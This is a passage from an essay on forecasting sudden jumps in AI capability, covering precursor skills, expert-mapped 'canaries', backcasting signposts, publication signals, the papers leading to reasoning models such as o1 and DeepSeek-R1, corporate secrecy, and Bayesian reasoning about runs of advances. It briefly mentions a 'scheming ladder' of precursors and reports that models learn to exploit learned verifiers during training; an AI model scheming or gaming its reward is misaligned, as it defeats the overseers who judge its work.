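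That reassurance depends on the claim that the skill is necessary, which is hard to establish. A thief who can't pick a lock may bribe a guard. Pistillo and Stix also write that a thief with locksmithing skills is "more effective" than one without, which is much weaker than saying the skills are necessary. AI developers have found ways around apparent requirements before, as when o1 outscored GPT-4o without being any better at predicting text.

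Pistillo and Stix want developers to report these skills to government AI institutes as soon as they find them, before releasing the model. In his later paper, Pistillo proposes that standards bodies agree on a common list, which companies would use to decide when to add safeguards. He suggests the list could also serve as a "best-guess forecasting tool". Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) lists clearer early warning among the advantages. Neither benefit can be judged yet, because the scheme has no record of forecasts. The scheming ladder is only an illustration, with no dates or probabilities that could be tested.

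### Canaries

The ladder also leaves open how to choose which skills to watch. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed asking experts and mapping their answers. They call a milestone a canary if many later milestones depend on it, after the birds that once warned miners of bad air. In an earlier workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, they explain that an article by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni gave them the idea.

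The method begins with a varied group of experts and an event that someone wants warning of, such as the automation of half of all jobs. The organisers ask machine learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about human abilities that machines lack. They don't ask for a list of steps towards the event, because nobody is trained to answer that.

The organisers then turn each limit into a milestone. For example, if an expert complains that a network forgets old tasks when it learns new ones, the milestone is a network that can keep learning without forgetting.

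Next, the experts work in groups to draw a causal graph with a point for each milestone. An arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. The experts can also weight each arrow by how strong they think the influence is. The groups then combine their graphs, discuss the differences and vote on any that remain.

Finally, they count the arrows leaving each milestone, and the milestones with clearly more than the rest are the canaries. The 2021 paper also treats bottlenecks as canaries. These are milestones that block the only path to a series of others.

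Cremer and Whittlestone tried part of this on high-level machine intelligence, their term for AI that performs as well as an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for paid work. In 2019 and early 2020 they drew on interviews with 25 experts, including nine in machine learning, five computer scientists specialising in AI, three philosophers and one specialist in animal cognition. One of the opening questions was what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do. They compiled the answers into a table of 34 milestones, including grammar, common sense and conscious perception.

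Cremer and Whittlestone's method calls for bringing experts together to draw the graph, but they drew this one themselves and describe it as far from definitive. They identified three canaries from it.

| Canary | What it means | What it should help to unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol-like representations | Breaking what the system takes in into separate, abstract parts that it can recombine | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory |
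| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge so that the system can find it, reuse it and update it | Continual learning, learning from changing data, acting where rewards come late |
| Positing unobservables | Using concepts for things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

The workshop paper had named only the first two, although it used the same number of interviews and the same list of milestones. So whether a milestone became a canary depended partly on how Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows and how many arrows they thought were enough. They said so in 2020, when they called their graph one of many possible mappings and cited a survey in which experts found many different relations between AI milestones plausible.

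### How the canaries fared

If the graph was right, AI should have reached the canaries before the abilities that depend on them. By late 2026, it had reached many of the later milestones. Grammar was hardly an obstacle by 2020, when GPT-3 was writing fluent English. Over the next few years, models learned to answer questions about long texts and pictures. They reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 they proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

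Symbol-like representations should have come before the grammar and the mathematics, but there is no agreed test for them. Nobody can say when language models acquired them, or be sure that they work as the experts had in mind. A forecaster relying on this canary would have had nothing to observe until the abilities themselves appeared.

Whether language models have flexible memory depends on the definition. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't keep learning from its work as a person does, but it can use earlier parts of the text it is processing and write notes to read later. If that counts, language models already had a simple form of this canary in 2020, when Cremer and Whittlestone listed it as a future milestone. If it doesn't, models have become much more capable without it. Cremer and Whittlestone argued that a system would need flexible memory to carry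 out plans with long delays between actions and rewards, yet Claude Opus 4.6 can often finish software tasks that take a person several hours.

Positing unobservables has the same problem. Language models often discuss people's intentions, but they learned to do so from text, and the definition concerns things missing from a visual scene. No particular result marks when a model became able to posit such things.

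The list's 34 milestones also omit the advance that mattered most for measured progress after 2024, which was training a model to work through long intermediate steps. The closest milestone is hierarchical decomposition, the ability to break a task into smaller parts, but it was not a canary. Another milestone, scalability, was the ability to take on more without disproportionately more data, compute or weights, but developers made much of their early progress by using enormous amounts of all three.

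So the canaries have no record of success, though this was a weak test of the method. The two authors skipped the group discussion that was meant to correct individual mistakes, and they chose an event so broad that people could disagree about whether it has happened. Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that the only way to learn the method's accuracy is to try it and track its predictions.

Precursors should be easier to identify for a narrower event, such as Cremer and Whittlestone's other example, the use of AI to manipulate voters. They suggest interviewing people who run online political campaigns, who might say that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language specialists could then map the improvements that would make bots more convincing. Cremer and Whittlestone offer sentiment analysis, the detection of emotion in text, as a possible canary. Language models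 have since improved at conversation as a whole, so a regulator watching only sentiment analysis would probably have been tracking the wrong capability.

Counting arrows would be a problem even in a well-run study. Splitting "grammar" into three milestones adds two arrows to whatever comes before it, although nothing about AI has changed. Cremer and Whittlestone recognise that later research may split milestones and add connections, and that this could create new canaries. The count also measures how many things a milestone could affect, while someone forecasting one stated jump needs to know how strongly the milestone affects that jump. A milestone with a single strong arrow to the jump could be a better warning than one with ten weak arrows to other things.

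Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch too many canaries than too few, because they think wasting some effort on monitoring is better than missing a major change. That makes sense if an alarm only prompts closer attention, but it is harder to defend if each alarm leads to a ban or an expensive safeguard. They did not measure how often their canaries would raise false alarms. They also point out that some canaries could lead to later abilities so quickly that nobody would have time to prepare.

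### Signposts

Canaries start from what AI can't do today. Backcasting works in the opposite direction, from an imagined future event back to what would have to happen first. The observable conditions along the way become signposts. A US National Research Council committee recommends this method in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a study for two defence bodies that wanted warning of such technologies.

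In its second report, the National Research Council committee imagines an army that can move its troops without petrol. Analysts would ask what could bring this about, and a change in the oil price or in regulation might matter as much as a better engine. The first report gives a similar example for cars, where analysts would track the petrol price at which drivers switch and the price and performance of batteries and alternative fuels. Analysts then set a threshold for each measure and keep checking the measure against it. The committee advises low thresholds for signs of high-impact events and high thresholds for the rest, so that it takes less evidence to raise an alarm about the most serious possibilities.

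The forecaster could do this for her chemistry benchmark, where a jump of 25 points means a score of at least 59%. Working backwards, she might decide that a model would first have to reach 50% on a sample of the tasks at any cost, and that the cost would then have to fall below $5 a question. She could observe both, and she would have written them down before seeing the result, so signposts are easier to check than a canary such as flexible memory. But she can only set them along routes she has thought of. If a developer reaches 59% with a cheap specialised model, the jump will happen without either signpost appearing first.

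In 2007 the committee's defence sponsors commissioned a forecasting platform called X2, later renamed Signtific, where experts and members of the public could post signals of change and discuss them. When the committee wrote its first report, the platform had not produced enough data for a meaningful analysis, according to the National Research Council. Its follow-up, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010), was supposed to evaluate the results, but the committee found them "of no use in producing a forecast", partly because they contained too few signals and signposts. The sponsors changed the committee's task, and it worked on designs for a new system instead.

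This was mainly a failure to collect material, and it doesn't show whether good signposts would have predicted anything. The committee and the participants who commented at its November 2009 workshop thought someone could build a better system, but they weren't judging how accurate its forecasts would be.

The committee's first report also says that analysis after a disruptive event often finds that all the necessary information had been available. That may be true, but it doesn't show that people could have picked that information out from everything else beforehand.

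### Signals from papers, citations and patents

Canaries and signposts both require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Publication data seem to avoid this, because a computer can scan all the papers in a field and flag whatever is growing unusually fast. The National Research Council committee counted nearly 8 million scientific papers worldwide between 1996 and 2006, or about 800,000 a year. It suggested tracking how citations to a paper build up over time and watching for new technical terms. In its example of the latter, the number of writers who call semipermeable membranes important rises in a year from 1,750 to 2,000 in a field of 20,000 experts, or from just under 9% to 10%.

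The committee thought that such a figure could be very useful, but the example is invented, and no breakthrough in membranes follows it. To learn whether a rise of this size predicts a jump, someone would have to collect many such rises and count how often a jump followed. Most might reflect only a new grant programme or a popular conference.

A surge of papers often has the same cause as the jump that follows it. When money and attention flow into a subject, more people write about it, and some of them may also produce the jump. If so, someone who already follows the funding learns little from the surge. The committee recommends tracking investment directly, including venture capital, corporate research budgets and government grants.

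Citations also take time to build up, so the forecaster may lose months of lead time if she waits until the January paper has fifty of them. The committee warns that citation counts can favour conventional wisdom, which is a serious fault in a method for detecting surprises.

Secrecy may be the largest problem in finding precursors for AI. OpenAI did not publish a full account of how it trained o1, so a count of papers would have missed the most important work on the subject. For research that companies keep to themselves, the committee suggests indirect evidence such as patent applications, trade conferences and interviews. But patents are a poor substitute for papers. By the committee's account, companies use less than 2% of the patents they file, and a fast-moving company can become very successful before the patent office grants any. The committee still thought that patent applications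 could reveal clusters and new uses of a technology.

The committee proposed all these measures without testing them against later events. *Forecasting Technology Discontinuities in the ICT Industry* (2015) comes a little closer to a test. It asked 29 experts in information and communications technology to judge combinations of possible signals, and inferred how much weight they gave to each one. The experts gave most weight to how much users would benefit from a new technology. Those employed by companies in the industry gave more weight to legal frameworks, such as technical standards, than consultants and other outsiders did, while the outsiders gave more weight to profit margins and how easily people could combine a technology with others. The study shows which signals experts believe would help them predict a break with the past, but it did not check whether they would have been right.

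## Dating a precursor and measuring the warning it gave

Measuring how much warning a precursor gave requires dating it, and most advances have several possible dates. A laboratory often posts a paper months after getting the result. Other groups then try to repeat the work, and it may take years for people to see why it mattered.

Suppose the university group behind the forecaster's January paper first got its technique to work the previous August. A second group repeats the result in May, and the chemistry jump comes the following February. Most chemists and AI researchers don't agree that the technique was important until the jump happens. The lead time is 18 months counting from the first working result, 13 from the paper, nine from the repetition, and zero from general agreement.

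A forecaster outside the laboratory can use only what was public on the day she warned, so her lead time cannot start in August. It can start in January if her argument rests on the January paper alone. If she thinks one unrepeated result is too weak to act on, it starts in May, when her evidence was complete. She may recognize the paper's importance before anyone else does, but someone who tests her method years later must not credit her with an insight that people had only after the jump.

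### The papers that came before reasoning models

Reasoning models are a good test case because the published steps leading to them are easy to date, and Epoch AI found that progress sped up when the models arrived.

The first step came in October 2021, when OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The paper released 8,500 school-level problems that take two to eight steps each. Language models did badly on them because an early mistake usually ruins the rest of the solution. Cobbe's team had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

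The paper also gave readers a reason to stop relying on model size. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend for models without a verifier and estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> weights to solve 80% of the problems, over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. Using more compute on each question looked less demanding, but scores rose only until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from. They then fell, probably because a bigger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

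In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large model could do better without extra training. They put eight worked examples, with the intermediate steps written out, before each question, and the model then wrote out its own steps. On Cobbe's school problems, Google's PaLM beat the fine-tuned GPT-3 with its verifier. The method helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without the method.

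Wei and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from extra computation alone. They had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, and the scores were about the same as without the steps. A forecaster could reasonably have taken this as a sign that letting models run longer would not be enough.

An analyst dating a precursor has to check which version of the paper she is reading, because researchers can replace a preprint with a revised version under the same entry. The current version of the chain-of-thought paper cites follow-up work on its own method, so it can't be the text that went online in January, and some of its results may have reached readers later.

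Two months later, in *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own written reasoning. They had it answer thousands of questions with its reasoning written out, trained it on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and repeated the process. When the model failed a question, they showed it the answer and asked it for reasoning that led there, since otherwise it would learn nothing from the problems it couldn't solve. A model with six billion weights trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times its size.

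Zelikman and colleagues noted that their loop approximates reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They left the connection for others to investigate. In hindsight, their paper is the closest of the early ones to what developers later did with reasoning models, but in 2022 it only showed a result for a small model on fairly easy questions.

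In May 2023 OpenAI returned to verifiers in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The team paid people to judge each step of 75,000 solutions, about 800,000 steps in all, and trained a verifier on those judgements. Choosing among solutions written by a version of GPT-4, the verifier picked a correct one for 78% of 500 problems from MATH, a much harder benchmark. Its advantage over a verifier trained only on final answers grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

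Lightman and colleagues explain that an earlier comparison, by Uesato and others in 2022, had found little difference in the final results when both kinds of verifier were tried on school mathematics. Lightman's team used a more capable model, far more human feedback and harder problems. Before May 2023, a forecaster who followed the literature closely would have thought, based on the 2022 result, that step-by-step checking added little.

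Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, though they called it "a natural next step."

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced the result of that step, o1, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1 as a model that learned to use its chain of thought productively through large-scale reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. o1 reached 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts, a method much like the verifiers of 2021. OpenAI also showed that accuracy rose smoothly with more training and more thinking time, but did not explain how to reproduce the method.

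*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, describes a training method in which the model attempts each question 16 times, a simple rule checks the final answers, and training strengthens the attempts that did better than the group's average. The first version, R1-Zero, learned without human examples of reasoning. During training, its score on the same AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer without anyone asking for that.

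DeepSeek decided against learned verifiers for reasoning tasks because a model learns to exploit their mistakes during heavy training. The 2021 paper on verifiers and the 2023 paper on step-by-step judgements were therefore not enabling advances for R1, though they may have been for o1. They fit better as leading results, because they showed early that mathematics scores could rise a long way without a larger model. DeepSeek did need written reasoning and rewards for correct answers, which Wei's and Zelikman's papers had described in 2022.

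### What happened inside OpenAI, and what leaked

TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* dates OpenAI's breakthrough to 2023, when the company's researchers combined language models, reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering. None of these was new individually. Insiders first called the project Q* and later Strawberry.

A remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may narrow down the date. In mid-November 2023, the day before the board dismissed him, he told a conference audience that he had been in the room for a major advance "in the last couple of weeks". Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, thought Altman might have meant Q*. If so, OpenAI had the result about ten months before it announced o1. If the result can only be dated to some time in 2023, the gap could be eight to twenty months.

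Hetzner's article repeated a Reuters report that Q* could solve grade-school mathematics. This should have sounded unimpressive to an outsider, since OpenAI had published a system six months earlier that solved most of a much harder test. An outsider would have had to know how Q* solved the problems to see why staff were excited, and the leak didn't include that.

The next leak, in July 2024, was more useful. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) described a special way of post-training models to improve their reasoning, which one source compared to STaR. Two people had seen demonstrations earlier that year in which the system answered science and mathematics questions that no commercial model could. Four others said OpenAI had been privately telling developers that it would soon release something with much better reasoning. Two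 days later, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that company leaders had told staff they were "on the cusp" of the next level of capability.

### How long the warning was

The dates give very different lead times for the same jump.

| Date chosen | What became public | Lead time before 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Answer verifiers | 35 months |
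| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting | 32 months |
| March 2022 | STaR | 30 months |
| May 2023 | Step-by-step verification, the last of the four papers | 16 months |
| November 2023 | First press reports of Q* | 10 months |
| July 2024 | Press report that likens Strawberry to STaR | 2 months |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's announcement of o1 | None |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's recipe and weights | 4 months too late |

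STaR alone accounts for most of this range. It gave 30 months of warning counting from the paper's publication, and two months counting from when someone told the press that OpenAI was doing something similar. Anyone who waited for an independent laboratory to train a strong reasoning model with a published method would have had no warning, because that happened only after the jump.

The length of the warning also depends on the end date chosen. Counting to o1's full release in December instead of the September preview adds three months to every figure. A government worried about models that can't be withdrawn once released might count to January 2025, when DeepSeek let anyone download R1. The verifier paper came 39 months before that.

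A long lead time doesn't mean a warning would have been correct. Suppose the forecaster had followed mathematics instead of chemistry, with the same one-year deadline. A warning when any of the four papers appeared would have been a false alarm, because the year would have run out before o1. Even the latest, in May 2023, would have expired four months too soon. To be right, she would have had to warn after 12 September 2023, and the most specific public evidence from that period was the leaks.

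With a three-year deadline, all four of her warnings would have come true, the first with a month to spare. But a warning that something will happen within three years is less helpful to a company deciding when to finish a safeguard, and it is much easier to get right in a field that moves this fast.

### Who saw it coming

The people who built o1 were not sure it would work. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast recorded after the release, Brown said that he and others had believed in the general direction, but that the path "was never clear" and much of the earlier research had failed. Akkaya originally expected robotics to be the way forward.

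Lightman's account matters most here because he was the first author of the 2023 paper. He said he had started out with less conviction than Brown. He became convinced when a model trained with the new method scored higher on mathematics than any of the team's specially built systems. When the model got stuck, it identified its mistake and tried another approach, which he had doubted he would ever see a language model do. If he needed an unpublished result to be convinced, it is hard to argue that his paper should have convinced an outsider sixteen months before o1. The four papers also look more like a sequence now than they did then, because people have selected them knowing what followed.

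Some outsiders saw that such techniques were adding up. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published in December 2023, lists verifiers among the ways to improve a model after its main training, and estimates that judging each step instead of only the final answer gives a gain of about 8%. A gain of that size would lead a forecaster to expect steady improvement, not a jump from 12% to 74% on a hard exam.

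By July 2024, some people treated Strawberry as a preview of the next generation of models. The commentator Alberto Romero subtitled his article *OpenAI Project Leaked* (2024) "A glimpse of what's to come". He recalled that after the first leak, analysts and bloggers had come up with theories, some wilder than others, from the name Q* alone. Other experts were unmoved. Reuters noted that Yann LeCun, then at Meta and one of the founders of modern AI, had often said that language models could not reason as people do.

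Anyone who believed the leaks could have turned them into a proper warning by naming a test, a score and a deadline. They might have predicted that by the end of 2024 a model would solve half of the AIME problems at the first attempt. That prediction would have been right, with two months of lead time, but it would have depended on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not find out how close Strawberry was to release.

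### Unreleased models in 2025 and 2026

Companies were already keeping finished models to themselves before o1. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) recall in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and other work before it released GPT-4. Since then, outsiders have increasingly learned what AI can do from models they can't use.

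OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gave outsiders some warning about future products, because the company announced the result before it released the techniques in a product. Alexander Wei, a member of the team, told Scientific American that the team's mathematics results had improved a lot and that it then made "a mad dash" to prepare a model in the last few months before the contest. The public did not see the improvement that had persuaded him to try. According to TechCrunch, the model was a newer kind of system in which several agents explored different ideas at once, and OpenAI had new training techniques for skills that are hard to check automatically. TechCrunch expected some of the gains to show up in GPT-5, which had not yet been released.

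The same thing happened in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 10 July, according to Alberto Romero, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved another conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. Because the problems are different, the two months between the results are only a rough guide to how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones. On 1 August the company announced ten more results, this time from an unreleased version of its next major model.

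Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 thought that companies or governments would increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on models that could speed up AI research itself, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release.

The most common reason (12 interviews) was that a public release would help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers said that companies would rather spend scarce computing power on their own research than on serving customers. But researchers in ten interviews pointed out that companies need revenue and have to keep their investors happy, which pushes them to release. These are guesses about the future from a small group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of them because they had written about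 AI that improves itself.

### How secrecy changes what outsiders see

When the date of an internal result is known, it is easy to calculate how much warning outsiders lost to secrecy. It is the time between the result and its publication. If OpenAI had its result in early November 2023, its own staff had about ten months to prepare for o1. Outsiders who trusted the Strawberry report had two months, eight fewer than the staff. Pistillo and Stix's proposal that developers tell government institutes about such findings before release could have given officials most of those eight months.

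Secrecy can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by two points a month on some benchmark, and the company waits six months before releasing each model. The public scores rise at the same rate but stay 12 points behind. On 1 January the best public score is 40 and the best internal score is 52. Then a rival appears, and on 1 April the company releases its newest model without the usual wait. That model scores 58, while the public trend would have reached only 46.

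By AI Impacts' formula, gaining 18 points in three months is a jump of half a year, because that gain usually takes nine months. Nothing unusual happened inside the company, and the jump is exactly as long as the delay that disappeared. A constant delay produces no jump, because it shifts the whole public curve later without changing its shape.

If internal progress is steady and the public trend shows its true pace, ending a six-month delay in making that progress public can produce a jump of at most six months' progress. An eightfold rise in the length of tasks AI can do would equal 21 months of progress on METR's original trend, so ending the delay would account for six of those months and something else would have to explain the other 15.

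The jump with o1 was real, but outsiders learned of it late because OpenAI kept it secret. Lightman saw the new method overtake everything else his team had tried, so the improvement was sudden inside OpenAI too. On a finer scale, even that improvement was partly gradual. DeepSeek's training record for R1-Zero shows the AIME score climbing over some 10,000 training steps, with one sharp rise after about 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer. Someone who saw only the scores before and after training would have taken the whole climb for a single jump.

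## How much a run of advances should change a forecast

The forecaster with the chemistry benchmark started from a base rate of one in ten. By 1 July she has seen three papers in six months, each of which could be a precursor. A run of advances is several candidate precursors published close together, and she can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a run should change her forecast.

A forecaster needs to know how often a run of advances comes before a jump and how often one appears when no jump follows. Suppose that 10 of every 100 periods have a jump, and that a run appears before 80% of jumps but also in 30% of the periods without a jump. Of 100 periods, 8 would have a run followed by a jump, and 27 would have a run with no jump. A jump would therefore follow 8 of the 35 runs, so seeing a run would raise the chance of a jump from 10% to 23%.

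With several pieces of evidence it is easier to work in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A chance of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears before jumps than at other times. Here it is 80% ÷ 30%, or about 2.7. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives about 2.7 to 9, which is again a probability of 23%.

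If a forecaster sees no run of advances, the chance of a jump falls to 2 in 65, or 3%. If she warns whenever she sees a run, she will give 27 false alarms for every 8 correct warnings. This policy makes sense only if a missed jump does at least 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

### Which number matters most

| What changes | Chance of a jump after a run |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% |
| The base rate is 5% | 12% |
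| The base rate is 20% | 40% |
| Runs precede 40% of jumps | 13% |
| Runs precede every jump | 27% |
| Runs appear in 60% of quiet periods | 13% |
| Runs appear in 15% of quiet periods | 37% |
| Runs appear in 5% of quiet periods | 64% |

Even if a run of advances came before every jump, the chance of a jump after a run would rise only from 23% to 27%. A forecaster gains much more from a sign that is rare in quiet periods. Unfortunately, few people keep records of the runs that led nowhere, so the number she is least likely to have is how often runs occur in quiet periods.

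The forecast also depends heavily on the base rate, and hers is uncertain. She found four jumps in forty periods, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%. With the same likelihood ratio, the chance of a jump after a run could be anywhere from 7% to 45%.

### Several signs at once

Suppose each of the three papers has a likelihood ratio of 3. The January paper raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is an increase from a 10% chance to 25%. The March paper raises the chance to 50%, and the June paper raises it to 75%.

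Multiplying like this is correct only if the signs are independent both among periods that end in a jump and among quiet periods. Within each group, seeing one sign must not make the others any more or less likely. If all three papers exist because a new generation of chips arrived, the second and third add no evidence to the first, so she should multiply by 3 only once, which gives 25%.

Real signs don't track their causes perfectly. Suppose new chips arrive in 60% of the periods before jumps and in 20% of quiet periods. Suppose also that each sign appears in 90% of periods with new chips and 10% of periods without them.

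| Signs seen | Chance if she treats them as independent | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 36% | 24% |
| Three | 55% | 25% |

Even a hundred such signs would leave her forecast at 25%, because they can only make her certain that the chips arrived. To avoid counting the same news repeatedly, she should look only at periods that already had the January and March results, and compare how often the June result appears in those that end in a jump with how often it appears in those that don't.

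### Why AI advances come together

AI models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. *One Capability or Many* (2026) cites a study of 591 models on twelve tests that found an average correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found a weaker average correlation of 0.56.

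A formula gives a rough estimate of how much such correlations reduce the effect of several signs on a forecast. If three equally strong signs are normally distributed, and each pair has the same correlation ρ in both jump periods and quiet ones, they count as 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ) independent signs. At a correlation of 0.73, that is about 1.2 signs. If each sign has a likelihood ratio of 3, the three together then raise a 10% chance of a jump to 30%, compared with 75% if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.56, they raise it to 34%.

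These figures are only illustrative, because the studies compare models of very different sizes and ages, and a large new model tends to beat a small old one at everything. The figures don't measure how often unusual advances coincide, which is what the forecaster needs to know.

Advances published close together probably often share a cause. Several laboratories may receive the same new chips within months of each other. Their researchers read the same preprints, so a useful technique can improve results on many benchmarks at once. Laboratories also copy each other, as DeepSeek may have done when it launched R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Even unrelated papers can appear together, because researchers hurry to finish them before the same conference deadline.

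Investment has a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most on AI are often the ones predicting the fastest progress, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their predictions. A company may also spend heavily just because it fears falling behind.

### Runs that happen by chance

Papers can also cluster without any common cause. Suppose papers that look like precursors appear at random, on average one every six months, and real precursors add two more in the six months before a jump. The forecaster calls three or more papers in six months a run. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events, then gives the probability of a run with and without an approaching jump as the field grows.

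| Ordinary papers per six months | Quiet periods with a run | Jumps preceded by a run | Chance of a jump after a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 58% | 44% |
| 2 | 32% | 76% | 21% |
| 4 | 76% | 94% | 12% |

If there are four times as many ordinary papers but the same number of real precursors, a run becomes almost useless for predicting a jump. A forecaster could require eight papers to count as a run, which would bring the chance of a jump after a run back up to 36%, but then only a quarter of jumps would follow a run.

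A forecaster who follows many subjects is more likely to see a run by chance. If she followed twenty unrelated benchmarks, each with an average of one ordinary paper every six months, she would see at least one chance run in about 81% of six-month periods.

### When a run is worth more than its parts

Sometimes dependence makes a run more informative. Suppose a jump can come only after researchers remove three obstacles, and each obstacle is gone in half of all periods, independently of the others. All three are gone in one period out of eight, and a jump follows in 80% of those, so the base rate is still 10%.

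If a forecaster learns that one obstacle is gone, the chance of a jump rises to 20%. With two gone it is 40%, and with all three gone it is 80%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios as if the signs were independent would have given only 56% for all three, because the removal of each obstacle is stronger evidence once the others are gone.

A forecaster can only reason this way if she has named the obstacles beforehand. Almost any paper removes some obstacle, so after reading three papers she can easily think of three obstacles that they removed.

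The results also have to be real. If each paper has a 70% chance of having truly removed its obstacle, the chance that all three are gone is only 34%, and the chance of a jump falls from 80% to 27%. If independent teams reproduce the results and raise her confidence in each to 95%, the chance of a jump rises to 69%. A second paper by the same team on the same test data would raise her confidence less, since it might repeat the same mistake.

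Finally, she should be able to say how the advances work together. The January technique helps a model notice its own mistakes, and the June paper shows that extra compute raises scores on the hard tasks. These fit together because a model that can recognise a bad plan can use the extra compute to write another. She can test this by checking whether scores rise faster with compute in models trained with the January technique. The March result on school-level problems has no clear place in this mechanism, so she has two connected steps and a possible leading result, a weaker run than three papers in six months suggests.

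The four papers that came before o1 would have had mixed results on these tests. The first named an obstacle: an early mistake usually ruins the rest of a solution. The last suggested reinforcement learning as the next step. But the teams were not very independent, because two of the papers came from OpenAI and shared an author, and Google researchers worked on the other two.

### What a run adds to a trend line

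The simplest alternative is to extend the trend. The chemistry benchmark has been rising by six points a year, presumably in part because of new techniques, so the trend already includes the effect of a normal supply of good papers. A run of advances should change her forecast only if it is better than what the field usually produces.

Trend lines are hard to beat on broad measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolates its combined capability score from September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived. The paper chose that date because it was about the worst time to draw a straight line, yet the forecast for the following year was only slightly too low. Someone who had read all the right papers would have had little to correct in that forecast, although scores on particular exams rose enormously over the same period.

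Forecasters can also have good reasons to expect a break from the trend and still be wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes arguments for very fast progress that year that he had found fairly compelling. Developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, and he thought models might already have reached an eight-hour time horizon on METR's software tasks. Progress did speed up, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days instead of the historical 210, but there had been no very large jumps by August.

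The next year, a forecaster who stayed close to the trend was too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the trend in January implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She guessed 24 hours, in case the recent speed-up was real. By early March, METR had already estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The estimate was very uncertain, but there were still ten months left in the year for the time horizon to grow.

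Sarma and colleagues say the basic weakness of extrapolation is that it assumes continuity and so cannot predict a break. They think that separate trends, such as those in compute and in benchmark scores, can support each other when they agree. That support is limited, because if more compute raises the scores, the two trends are partly the same evidence.

A forecaster can also wait for progress to accelerate and try to detect the change quickly. In simulations with moderate noise, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but its false alarm rate was 38%. Even if the method never missed an acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a 10% chance to 23%. That is no stronger evidence than the invented run of papers, and it arrives after the acceleration has started.

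Benchmark trends may also be the wrong thing to extrapolate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that these trends greatly overstate the length of task AI can finish in real research. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, and says the gap between benchmarks and real research widened between June and October 2026. If he is right, a run of advances could correctly predict a jump on a benchmark and still be a poor guide to how AI performs in real work.

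### The case for continuity

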